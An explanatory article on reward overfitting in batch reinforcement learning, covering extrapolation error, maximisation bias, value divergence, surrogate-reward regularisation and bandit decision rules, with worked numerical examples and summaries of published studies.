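# Reward overfitting in batch reinforcement learning and its regularisation with surrogate rewards

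## What it means to learn from a fixed batch of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. In batch (or offline) reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of what an earlier decision-maker observed, what it did and what reward followed. The agent never acts during training, so its estimates of which actions lead to high rewards can fit the log closely and still be wrong about the world. The behaviour it learns can then fail in use even though every number computed in training looked good. One name for this failure is reward overfitting. Some remedies have the agent optimise a modified reward, called a surrogate reward.

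### States, actions and values

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of what a state might hold. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

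The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

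With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

Many algorithms reach a good policy by way of a value function. The Q-function of a policy π, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. Once an agent has the Q-function of the best policy it needs no further planning, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest value. That Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write in this form:

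$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. A Bellman backup turns this definition into an update. It computes that average from the current value estimates, then moves the action's estimated value towards the result.

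Suppose a controller runs one set of traffic lights. The queue on the main road is either long or short, the controller can hold the green light or switch it, and the reward is the number of cars that clear the junction in the next minute. In one logged transition, the queue is long, the controller holds the green light, four cars clear the junction, and the queue becomes short. The current estimates for the short queue are 10 for holding and 12 for switching. With γ = 0.9, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8. If the old estimate for holding in a long queue was 10, and each update moves halfway to its target, the new estimate is 12.4.

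Only the 4 in that sum came from the log. The 12 is an estimate, and training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Nine-tenths of any error in the 12 carries over into the target. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a common batch algorithm, fitted Q, as a sequence of ordinary regressions in which the function from each round supplies part of the labels for the next. In most modern work that function is a neural network rather than a table, so it returns a value for every state and action, even combinations that appear rarely or never in the log. Errors in the values of those combinations are called extrapolation error.

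### Who gathers the data, and when

The same backup can run on data from different sources, and Levine and colleagues describe three settings. In the classic online setting, the agent learns from data its current policy has just collected, and each improved policy collects the next data. An off-policy agent also learns from the experience of its earlier policies, which it keeps in a replay buffer and adds to as it trains. A batch agent learns from a fixed buffer that someone filled before training began, and its policy first acts in the environment after training ends.

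An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can be used unchanged as a batch method, though often a poor one, if its buffer is filled in advance and it collects no new samples. "Batch" and "offline" mean the same thing here. Levine and colleagues prefer "offline" because "batch" can also mean the handful of examples that a learning algorithm processes at one time.

People accept the restriction because letting a policy learn by trial and error is often unacceptable. No hospital would let a half-trained policy choose treatments, but hospitals do keep treatment records. Jiang and Xie add that a simulator is hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, whereas a log can come from normal operations.

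The policy that produced the log is called the behaviour policy. It may be that of the doctors on a hospital ward, or of a partly trained game-playing program like the one that generated the ten million transitions used in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019). It may also be unknown. When several policies contributed to the log, authors commonly refer to them as a single behaviour policy.

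How much an agent can learn from the log depends on the log's coverage, meaning how well it samples the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The same log can cover one policy well and another hardly at all. To measure coverage, Jiang and Xie divide the discounted share of time that the new policy would spend on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the log, and take the largest result. If a policy would spend 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log, the ratio is at least 20, and their guarantee requires at least twenty times as many transitions as it would with a ratio of 1. If the pair never occurs in the log, the ratio is infinite, and Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Unlike an online agent, a batch agent cannot improve coverage by exploring, because the behaviour policy has already collected all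 of its data.

In theory, the log need not cover everything. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes only that the log covers the best policy under the paper's objective. This is closer to practice than full coverage, since the driving logs used as an example in *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory, cover little beyond what human drivers do. But according to the same guide, an agent can stray from a well-covered policy and do worse, so covering a good policy does not ensure that the agent finds it.

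### Three beliefs about reward

A log also defines a decision problem, the empirical MDP. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) build it from counts in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*. The estimated probability of a transition is the number of times it occurs in the log, divided by the number of times its state and action occur together. The estimated reward is the mean of the rewards logged for that transition. If a state-action pair never occurs in the log, they assume every next state is equally likely, and they assign any unseen transition the average reward of the whole log. Any method that must return a number for an unseen pair makes a similar choice, though a neural network makes it implicitly.

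Suppose the log of the junction holds 200 cases of "long queue, hold", with a mean reward of 4, and a single case of "long queue, switch", in a minute when nine cars happened to get through. In the empirical MDP, switching has a reward of 9 and always leads to the state that followed that one time. An agent that solves the empirical MDP perfectly may therefore have solved a problem quite different from the one at the junction.

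People often use what an agent "believes" about reward to mean different things. They can mean the average logged reward of an action, here 4 for holding and 9 for switching, which summarises the data and covers only the immediate reward. They can also mean the value function, which combines logged rewards with estimates of all later rewards and so can be wrong even if every logged reward is exact. Or they can mean a reward model, a separate function that developers train on human labels or preferences to predict reward where nobody logged any.

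The term "reward overfitting" is ambiguous in the same way. Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Augmented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Traffic Signal Optimization*, use it for a policy and value function that fit the logged rewards too closely. Their traffic controllers first improved with training and then got worse, which they attribute to a belief learned from the batch that "cannot be corrected". Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use it for a reward model whose test loss rises after one pass through the training data. They use a different term, reward overoptimisation, when a policy's true reward falls as it continues to train against the model. What Wu and colleagues call overfitting therefore looks more like what Zhu and colleagues call overoptimisation, and a literature search for the phrase alone will mix the two. In both usages,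 the agent ends up optimising against estimates that fit the batch but are wrong in the environment, so measured success diverges from real performance. A third usage refers to people tuning a hand-written reward function until it suits one learning algorithm, which Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found most experts doing. This is a separate problem that arises even where the agent can interact freely with the environment.

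### Regularisation without a test set

Overfitting is an old problem in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. A model with enough freedom fits the accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern, and then predicts new examples worse than a simpler model would. Regularisation is any device that takes some of this freedom away. A common one adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

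$$\text{training loss} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model's weights}$$

Stopping the training early is another. Either way the model fits the training data less well, in the hope of fitting new data better.

François-Lavet and colleagues carry the idea over to batch reinforcement learning with an exact definition. Let π* be the best policy in the environment, $\pi_D$ the policy that the algorithm derives from the actual log, and $\pi_\infty$ the policy it would derive from unlimited data. With *V* for the expected return in the real environment, the shortfall splits in two:

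$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_D) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_\infty)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_\infty) - V(\pi_D)}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

The second term, overfitting, is an average over the logs that chance might have produced. A coarser description of the state reduces this term but may increase the bias. Regularisation generally involves this kind of trade-off, and someone has to choose how strongly to regularise.

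In supervised learning, the developer sets aside some examples, trains on the rest with several values of λ, and keeps the model with the lowest loss on the held-out examples. Jiang and Xie think that people underrate the importance of this step. By the standard bound, a fixed classifier's error rate measured on 10,000 held-out examples is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate, with 95% probability.

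A batch agent's developer can hold out transitions too, but they come from the behaviour policy, like the training transitions. Levine and colleagues observe that the aim is to learn a policy that acts differently from what the log shows. A low held-out loss shows that the value function fits more data from the behaviour policy, but it does not measure the new policy's return.

A low loss does not guarantee accurate values, even when the log covers every state and action. If an environment never gives any reward and a value function assigns 10 to every action, then with γ = 0.99 each backup target is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The error on every transition, held out or not, is only 0.1, while the values are off by 10. Randomness in the environment distorts the loss further, because the squared error includes the noise in the targets. The value function under test supplies part of those targets,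 so a function with steadier targets can have a lower loss than a more accurate one.

An alternative is importance sampling, which uses held-out trajectories and gives more weight to those the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Its estimate of the return is right on average as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the new policy would take, but the estimate can have high variance. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability at each step, while the new policy always chooses a particular one. Over 20 steps, about one logged trajectory in a million matches the new policy throughout. That trajectory gets a weight of about a million, and the rest get zero.

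### Surrogate rewards

Regularisation in batch reinforcement learning can act on the policy, on the value function or on the reward. A surrogate reward is any reward that the agent optimises in place of, or in addition to, the reward that came with the problem. It takes several forms, here with *r* for the original reward:

| Form | Reward used in training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | $\min(r, c)$ | Anything above the ceiling *c* counts as *c* |
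| Mixed | $\alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,r'$ | A second reward $r'$ shares the weight |
| Shaped | $r + F(s,a,s')$ | An extra term steers the agent towards or away from some transitions |
| Penalised | $r - \lambda\,u(s,a)$ | The agent pays for actions that are rare in the log or unlike the behaviour policy's |

These forms can be combined, as in the surrogate reward clipping of Wu and colleagues, which mixes a reward for the whole road network with a clipped reward for each junction. Penalties for scarce data are one way to achieve pessimism, which means lowering estimates where there is little logged data so that the agent prefers well-observed actions.

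These forms can lead the agent to choose different actions, as the junction example shows when only the immediate reward is considered. Clipping every logged reward at 5 reduces the single reward of 9 for switching to 5. This is still higher than the average for holding, which was 4 and which clipping cannot raise. If we instead subtract a penalty of 6 divided by the square root of the number of observations, the estimate for switching, seen once, falls to 3. The estimate for holding, seen 200 times, falls only to about 3.6, so the agent holds the green light.

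## How an agent comes to overrate rewards, and why more training can make it worse

At the junction, one lucky minute made switching the lights look better than holding them. Such mistakes are more typical than rare for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the agent has overestimated it, and comparing estimates doesn't show which.

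### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Suppose a log covers eleven options in a single state, and every reward is 0 or 1. The behaviour policy tried one option 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6. It tried each of the other ten only twice, and their true average reward is 0.5. Each of these ten has a 25% chance of giving a reward of 1 both times. The chance that none of them does is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one has an average of 1 in the log. The agent then prefers that option to the one with 100 trials. It expects a reward of 1 but gets 0.5 on average, while the option with 100 trials would have given about 0.6.

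Taken singly, the ten estimates are fine. Each comes out at 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so each is right on average. The highest of the ten, however, averages about 0.97. In general, if $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the true values of the options and a hat marks an estimate that is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{q}_1, \dots, \hat{q}_n)] \ge \max(q_1, \dots, q_n)$$

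The problem gets worse with more actions and fewer trials of each, so a log with many actions and few trials of each is about the worst data for an agent that works by taking maxima. If the behaviour policy had tried each of the ten actions 100 times, the chance that any of them averaged above 0.6 would be about 16%, and the highest average in those cases would usually be only slightly above 0.6.

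### Values for actions that nobody logged

Two trials provide at least some evidence, but *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) examines what happens when there are no trials. According to the paper, extrapolation error enters during a value update, when the policy being learned picks an action in the next state that the log rarely or never pairs with that state.

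They trace the error to several related causes. The log may lack relevant data. It may also misrepresent a random environment because it records only a few of the possible outcomes. The training loss weights each transition by how often it appears in the log, so the network becomes accurate about what the behaviour policy did, which may differ from what the new policy will do.

When values are stored in a table instead of a network, the designer can partly control those of unlogged state-action pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a batch converges to the optimal values of an altered decision problem, in which every unlogged pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If all rewards are positive and the table starts at zero, the agent will never prefer an unlogged action to a logged one. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network,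 because updating the value of a logged pair also changes the values of other pairs.

Those shifts can be large. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, measured them in a two-layer network with two inputs. When they changed the prediction at (0.1, 0.2), the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) moved about 4.5 times as far. They attributed this to the network behaving like a linear function when its inputs are large, so its output keeps climbing. In their offline tasks, the actions with the highest estimated values drifted to the edge of the permitted range.

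When an agent has only a few discrete actions, its network often has a separate output for each. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a bias that follows from this design. If an action earns a positive reward in one state, training raises its value in similar states too, but leaves the values of the other actions there unchanged. Taking the maximum over actions then tends to select the raised action, even if it has never earned a reward in those states.

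The experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and an algorithm called DDPG. DDPG trains two networks: a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which outputs actions and adjusts them towards whatever the critic scores highest. The actor thus searches the space of actions for high estimates, and an error serves as well as a good action. The team trained agents that never acted in the environment on three kinds of log:

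- **Final buffer:** the complete record of another DDPG agent's training over one million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that the log would be varied.
- **Concurrent:** the growing record of an agent that trained at the same time. Both agents learned from identical data, but only one of them acted.
- **Imitation:** one million transitions from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the agent that did not act performed much worse than the one that had produced the data. The concurrent result is the most informative because it rules out poor data as the explanation. Both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions, yet the passive one fell behind in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's remained stable. Later "tandem" experiments built on this design. With expert data, the agent overestimated the value of actions the expert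 never took, soon switched to them, and failed to learn the task. Value estimates were unstable even with a large and varied log.

### How one wrong value reaches well-observed states

Bootstrapping makes an inflated value for an unlogged action more damaging by spreading it beyond the state where the action is available. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the episode, or go, which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, a familiar action gives a reward of 1 and an unfamiliar action gives none, and both end the episode. The log contains a thousand examples of each action except the unfamiliar one, which the network happens to value at 5.

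| State and action | Times logged | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A, go | 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| B, familiar | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B, unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The target for going is 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5. The agent therefore goes to B, takes the unfamiliar action and earns nothing, when it could have had 1.5 by stopping. Every logged reward and transition was correct. Another thousand examples of going from A would not correct the overestimate, and held-out examples would not reveal it, because they would all have the same target of 4.5.

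Fujimoto and colleagues write the error for a policy π as a recursion. Let ε be the true value minus the value learned from the batch. Then, in slightly condensed form,

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \text{error from mis-estimated transitions at }(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\varepsilon(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

For going from A, the first term is zero and the second is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so the whole error comes from B. In a longer chain, the discount factor shrinks this error only slowly. Ten steps before B, the inflated value would still contribute 1.74, enough to outweigh a guaranteed reward of 1.5.

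Because the backup takes the maximum, it spreads overestimates but mostly not underestimates. If the network had valued the unfamiliar action at −5, the backup would have used the familiar action's value of 1, and the error would not have spread. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same selection of positive errors in agents that keep collecting data, and argue that it reinforces itself as training proceeds. For fixed logs, *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still gives the combination of extrapolation and Bellman backups as the reason for keeping a policy close to actions that the data support.

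### Why performance rises and then falls

A batch agent often does well for a while and then gets worse, as the traffic controllers of Wu and colleagues did, partly because training fits frequent events first. The eleven options show how this happens if every estimate starts at 0 and each logged reward moves its option's estimate 1% of the way towards that reward. One pass through the log moves the well-tested option's estimate about 63% of the way to its average, but moves the estimate for an option with two lucky rewards only 2% of the way to 1. The agent therefore correctly prefers the well-tested option at first. At around the 46th pass, the lucky option's estimate overtakes 0.6 and the agent switches to that option, even though its fit to the log has improved throughout.

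Backups also delay the effect of overestimation. An inflated value in B takes one round of updates to reach A and another to reach the states before A. Early policies can therefore depend mostly on logged rewards, while later ones depend increasingly on overestimates selected by the maximum.

An agent's score can fall sharply as training continues. Yue and colleagues retrained Diffusion-QL, an offline method that restrains its policy by also training it to imitate the logged actions, on six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Averaged over the last ten checkpoints, it scored 29.6 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Its developers had published its best scores during training, which averaged 75.4. In one medium-sized maze, the final score was 0.0 and the best was 79.8. These comparisons mix reruns with published results, so the gaps may not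 be exact, but the team also observed the decline directly in a large maze. With weak imitation, the agent reached a decent score, then its value estimates began to diverge and its score fell to zero. With imitation twenty times as strong, it never got out of the maze, because the logged behaviour was too poor to copy.

The training loss gives little warning of this problem. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which applies a fitted-Q method to a real cart that must swing up and balance a pole, reports that the loss quickly becomes small and then fluctuates as the targets change. The loss was useful only for identifying runs that were learning nothing. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the measured quality of an offline policy can swing widely near the end of training, so it can depend heavily on where training stops.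 This makes things difficult for a developer who cannot test each checkpoint.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of the trouble comes from overfitting to too few samples. They used eight tasks small enough to solve exactly, including gridworlds, cliff-walking, simplified versions of two standard control problems and a random graph. Because they knew the true Q-function, they could replace parts of the learning algorithm with perfect versions and see which replacements mattered.

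Their sampled fitted Q-iteration runs the usual sequence of regressions, drawing new transitions for each round. An exact version uses every state-action pair with the true rewards and transition probabilities, so it has no sampling error. To isolate that error, the team saved the sequence of value functions from one ordinary run, then repeated the same regressions with different amounts of data. With fewer samples, the networks had higher error on the state-action pairs the policy visits. Separate runs with fewer samples also earned lower returns.

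They then varied the number of gradient steps (small adjustments to the network) per sample, using a version that stores its transitions in a replay buffer and adds 32 new ones each round. Intermediate numbers of steps worked best. The agent learned slowly with too few steps, while with too many it could learn quickly at first and then overfit. They also tested the effect on larger control tasks using TD3, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

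Stopping each regression at the ideal moment gave only a modest improvement, which suggests that overfitting within each regression is not the main problem. The team tested this with stopping rules that no real agent could follow. They ran each regression to convergence, then went back and kept the intermediate network with the lowest true Bellman error, or the one whose policy would earn the highest return. The improvement may have been modest because even perfect stopping does not correct errors in the targets. It is unclear how far the result carries over to fixed logs, since the buffer in these tests kept receiving fresh data, which could correct some mistakes.

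Two other results limit what regularisation can achieve. Large networks outperformed small ones despite overfitting, because the small networks' inability to represent the values well did more harm. Abrupt changes in the mix of training data from round to round were not associated with lower returns. But that test included every state-action pair and varied only their weights, so it does not apply to Fujimoto and colleagues' case, in which some actions are missing from the data altogether.

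### Fitting the actions that happened to be logged

Overfitting can arise without any bootstrapping. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) studied single-decision problems, in which the agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. They examined models flexible enough to fit their training objective perfectly at every logged context.

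The answer depends on the objective. A value-based method fits a function to the logged rewards and then takes the action with the highest prediction. A policy-based method directly adjusts the probabilities of actions so as to maximise an estimate of the policy's reward,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the context, $a_i$ the logged action, $r_i$ its reward and $p_i$ the probability with which the behaviour policy chose it. This is importance sampling applied to a single decision. It can judge a fixed policy fairly, but maximising it is another matter.

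Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 2 in some context, and the behaviour policy, which chooses each with probability 0.5, took the one with reward 1. The context contributes 1 × π/0.5 to the sum, and this term is largest when the new policy always takes the logged action. If the other action had been logged, the term would be largest when the new policy always took that one instead. A sufficiently flexible policy can maximise the term in every context, so it ends up copying the behaviour policy's random choices. In the value-based method, predicting rewards of 1 and 2 fits the data perfectly whichever action was logged. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable when a single prediction is optimal no matter which action was logged.

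They prove that instability reduces reward even on the contexts in the log. With two actions, the expected loss is at least τ, the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action, times the average reward gap over contexts where the objective is unstable. If the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin and the gap is 1 everywhere, this bound is 0.5, so the learned policy does no better than choosing at random. A more random behaviour policy can therefore increase the loss, although it gives better coverage. For value-based learning, they prove that the loss is at most $2/\sqrt{\tau}$ times the typical error of the value estimates, so any guarantee that a large model predicts rewards well also limits how much reward its choices lose.

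In a synthetic test, they trained networks on 100 contexts and redrew the logged actions 20 times, keeping the contexts and underlying rewards fixed. The policy-based method produced very different policies from one draw to the next, but the value-based method did not. They also turned CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, into a decision problem in which the agent picks a label and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding 0.1 to every reward made the policy-based objective unstable and led to large losses, while subtracting 0.1 made it stable. Neither shift changes which label is best, yet the direction of the shift determined whether the method overfitted.

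This favours value-based methods only within limits. The proofs require the behaviour policy to give every action some chance in every context, and the upper bound becomes useless as τ approaches zero. Action-stability also doesn't protect an agent from the ten poorly tested options, where noise in the rewards misleads it. A problem with one decision also has no next state from which an inflated value could spread.

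### Overfitting or divergence?

Since 2023, several groups have debated whether "overfitting" is the right word for what happens in value-based deep reinforcement learning. An overfitted model is ordinarily accurate on its training data. In value divergence, the estimates keep growing and can become impossibly large even for the logged transitions. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 10,000 is wrong whatever the data.

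States A and B show how divergence can start. In that example the value of the unfamiliar action stayed at 5, but in a network it would change. Suppose the value of going from A starts at 0, and each rise of 1 in that value raises the unfamiliar action's value by *k*. The value of going settles at about 8.2 if *k* = 0.5, and at 45 if *k* = 1. If *k* exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each rise in the estimate raises its target by a larger amount, so the values grow forever.

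Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation, and they derive a measure of it from how strongly an update at one input changes the network's output at another. When the measure is positive, their theory predicts divergence. In one run with plain gradient descent, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict that the values would become infinite at step 605, and the network broke down at that step. The theory leaves out a common safeguard, a slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the targets. It also assumes that training reaches a steady phase, which they observed but could not fully explain.

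Estimated values can keep rising with training even without sampling error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a classic example by Leemon Baird in which five states all lead to a sixth, the sixth leads back to itself, and no state gives any reward. The six values share a weight. From some starting points, each pass pushes the weight up five times and down once, so it grows without limit although every true value is zero. According to the survey, this kind of divergence requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together. A batch agent cannot avoid off-policy data, so only the other two can be changed. Jiang and Xie stress that even a function class containing the exact value function is often insufficient for learning it.

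Researchers disagree most about what happens when an agent trains many times on little data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that excessive training on the first few interactions could ruin all later learning, and attributed this to overfitting of early experience. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024). They collected 1,000 random transitions in a simulated task and trained the agent on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before letting it continue normally. The agent's value estimates for the collected state-action pairs started at sensible levels and then exploded. The team argues that if the agent had merely overfitted, its estimates would have been correct for data it had seen. Contrary to the earlier finding, agents could also recover, though slowly.

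Extrapolation probably triggered the divergence. When Hussing and colleagues added a term that pulled the policy towards logged actions, the divergence shrank considerably but did not vanish. They suspect that momentum in the optimiser, which carries past updates forward, amplifies the first bad estimates. Rescaling the network's internal features to a fixed length stopped the divergence in this experiment, whereas two standard regularisers, weight decay and dropout, only reduced it.

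Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, make the best case for blaming overfitting. They trained new agents on a successful agent's log without letting them act, which ruled out poor exploration, and then shuffled the log, which ruled out changes in the data over time. More updates per transition still harmed performance. Overestimation of unlogged actions explained only some of the failures, and error on held-out transitions was a better guide. When the team used that error to choose among four update rates on a simulated swimming task, its choices had an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Choices based on other measures averaged 2.2 to 2.4. Over seven tasks the advantage nearly disappeared, with an average rank of 1.61 against 1.70 for the best alternative. The team acknowledges that unlogged actions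 may be causing what looks like overfitting.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Li, Kumar and colleagues normalised the features in the last layer of their value networks to keep training stable. Hussing and colleagues later used a similar remedy against divergence, so the earlier paper was probably studying the problems that remain once divergence is prevented. Divergence may also be rare in easier settings. Fu, Kumar and colleagues saw it in only 0.9% of their 2019 experiments with function approximation, mostly on small problems with discrete actions, where an agent can't drift into distant regions of the action space.

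A third explanation is that the targets themselves are poor. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found that small networks trained on larger batches of examples had lower error on their training data but higher error on held-out data. Memorisation does not easily explain this, because larger networks, which can memorise more, had lower error on both. The team then trained a second network only to copy the first one's targets. When the first network was small, the second had high held-out error even if it was large. They conclude that low-capacity networks produce targets that generalise badly, and that fitting these targets more precisely does harm. Their agents kept collecting data, so the finding may not fully apply to training on a fixed log. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how networks lose their ability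 to learn, also reports that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable faults such as inactive neurons and growing weights.

The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. In one of Yue and colleagues' offline tests, layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, stopped divergence, but weight decay and dropout did not. They also cut nine standard logs of simulated walking and running down to a random 1% of their transitions. Every algorithm they tried then diverged, including those with deliberately conservative value estimates, and total scores fell to between about 50 and 150 points. Adding layer normalisation raised the score of one of them, conservative Q-learning, from 50 to 300. The best algorithms average over 90 points per task on the full logs, or more than 800 in total, and most of the remaining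 gap is presumably due to information in the missing 99%. On the full logs, layer normalisation made little difference.

Behaviour cloning is a useful check because it trains a policy to copy logged actions and has no values that could diverge. The evidence from it is mixed. *Sparse-Reg* (2025) held out 200,000 transitions from a standard benchmark and found that the error on them rose while the training error fell, and that performance worsened. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), performance kept improving long after the held-out loss had reached its minimum, possibly because a closer fit helps the policy follow the nearest logged stretch of behaviour. A rising held-out loss therefore does not prove that further training does harm.

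*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance often depends less on how well an algorithm learns values than on how it turns them into a policy and how well that policy performs in the states it encounters in use. An agent could therefore have accurate estimates for everything in the log and still fail when its actions lead to states outside it.

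## Why the error cannot be corrected without new interaction

Some wrong estimates fit the log as well as the right ones do, and no amount of training on that log will remove them. Suppose an option has succeeded in both of its two trials, which can make it look better than a well-tested option. The chance of that record is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the option's true mean is 0.5, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if its true mean is 0.9. The record is more likely with the higher mean but plausible with either, and training on the same two rewards again adds no evidence about which is correct.

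An agent's prior assumptions can determine which option it should choose from the same log. Suppose one option has succeeded in both of its trials and another has a mean reward of 0.6 over 100 trials. If the agent assumes from the start that half of all untested options have a true mean of 0.9 and the rest 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the first option a 76% probability of having a mean of 0.9. Its expected reward is then 0.81, so the agent should choose it. If the agent instead assumes that only one untested option in twenty has a mean of 0.9, the probability falls to 15% and the expected reward to 0.56, so the agent should choose the second option.

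New trials can also distinguish a mean of 0.9 from a mean of 0.5. If the agent tries the option ten more times and accepts 0.9 only after eight or more successes, it will be right about 93% of the time if the mean is 0.9 and about 95% of the time if the mean is 0.5.

When an action is missing from the log, the log fits every possible value of that action equally well. This limits all batch algorithms, because each computes its policy from the log alone. If two environments produce the same log, the algorithm gives the same policy in both, and if no single policy is optimal in both, that policy is suboptimal in at least one.

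An online agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them. It keeps choosing the lucky option and recording the results. If the option's true mean is 0.5 and half of the next eight trials succeed, its average falls to 0.6, and soon afterwards the agent goes back to the tested option. An underestimate is harder to correct, because an agent that avoids an action learns nothing more about it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the two corrections as a feedback loop in which exploitation exposes overestimates and exploration exposes underestimates. A batch agent gets neither kind of feedback because it collects no new data.

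### No best rule for choosing from a log

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the best way to guess when the log does not determine the answer. They used the simplest setting, a bandit, which is a decision problem with a single state and several options. The log holds $n_i$ rewards for option *i*, with average $\hat\mu_i$. The algorithm must choose one option, and its regret is the best option's true mean reward minus the chosen option's, averaged over the random draw of the log.

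They studied rules that choose the option with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A negative α penalises scarce data and makes the rule pessimistic. With α = 0 the rule is greedy and simply takes the highest average, while a positive α gives a bonus to poorly tested options. Applied to the two options above, the rules choose differently:

| Rule | Index after 100 trials, average 0.6 | Index after 2 trials, average 1 | When the rule's regret bound is small |
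|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, α = −1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Some good option is well tested |
| Greedy, α = 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Some good option and all options worse than it are well tested |
| Optimistic, α = 1 | 0.70 | 1.71 | All options worse than some good option are well tested |

No algorithm can push the worst-case regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tested option. Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules come within a logarithmic factor of that limit if α stays within a certain range on either side of zero. This includes the optimistic rules, even though optimism seems pointless for an agent that will never get to explore.

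The result has limited relevance to small logs because, with eleven options, the paper's upper bound on regret stays above 1, the largest regret possible, until every option has about 450 trials. Different decision rules also naturally have similar worst cases here, since the least-tested option may be very good or very bad, and a rule that either favours or avoids it will do badly in some environment.

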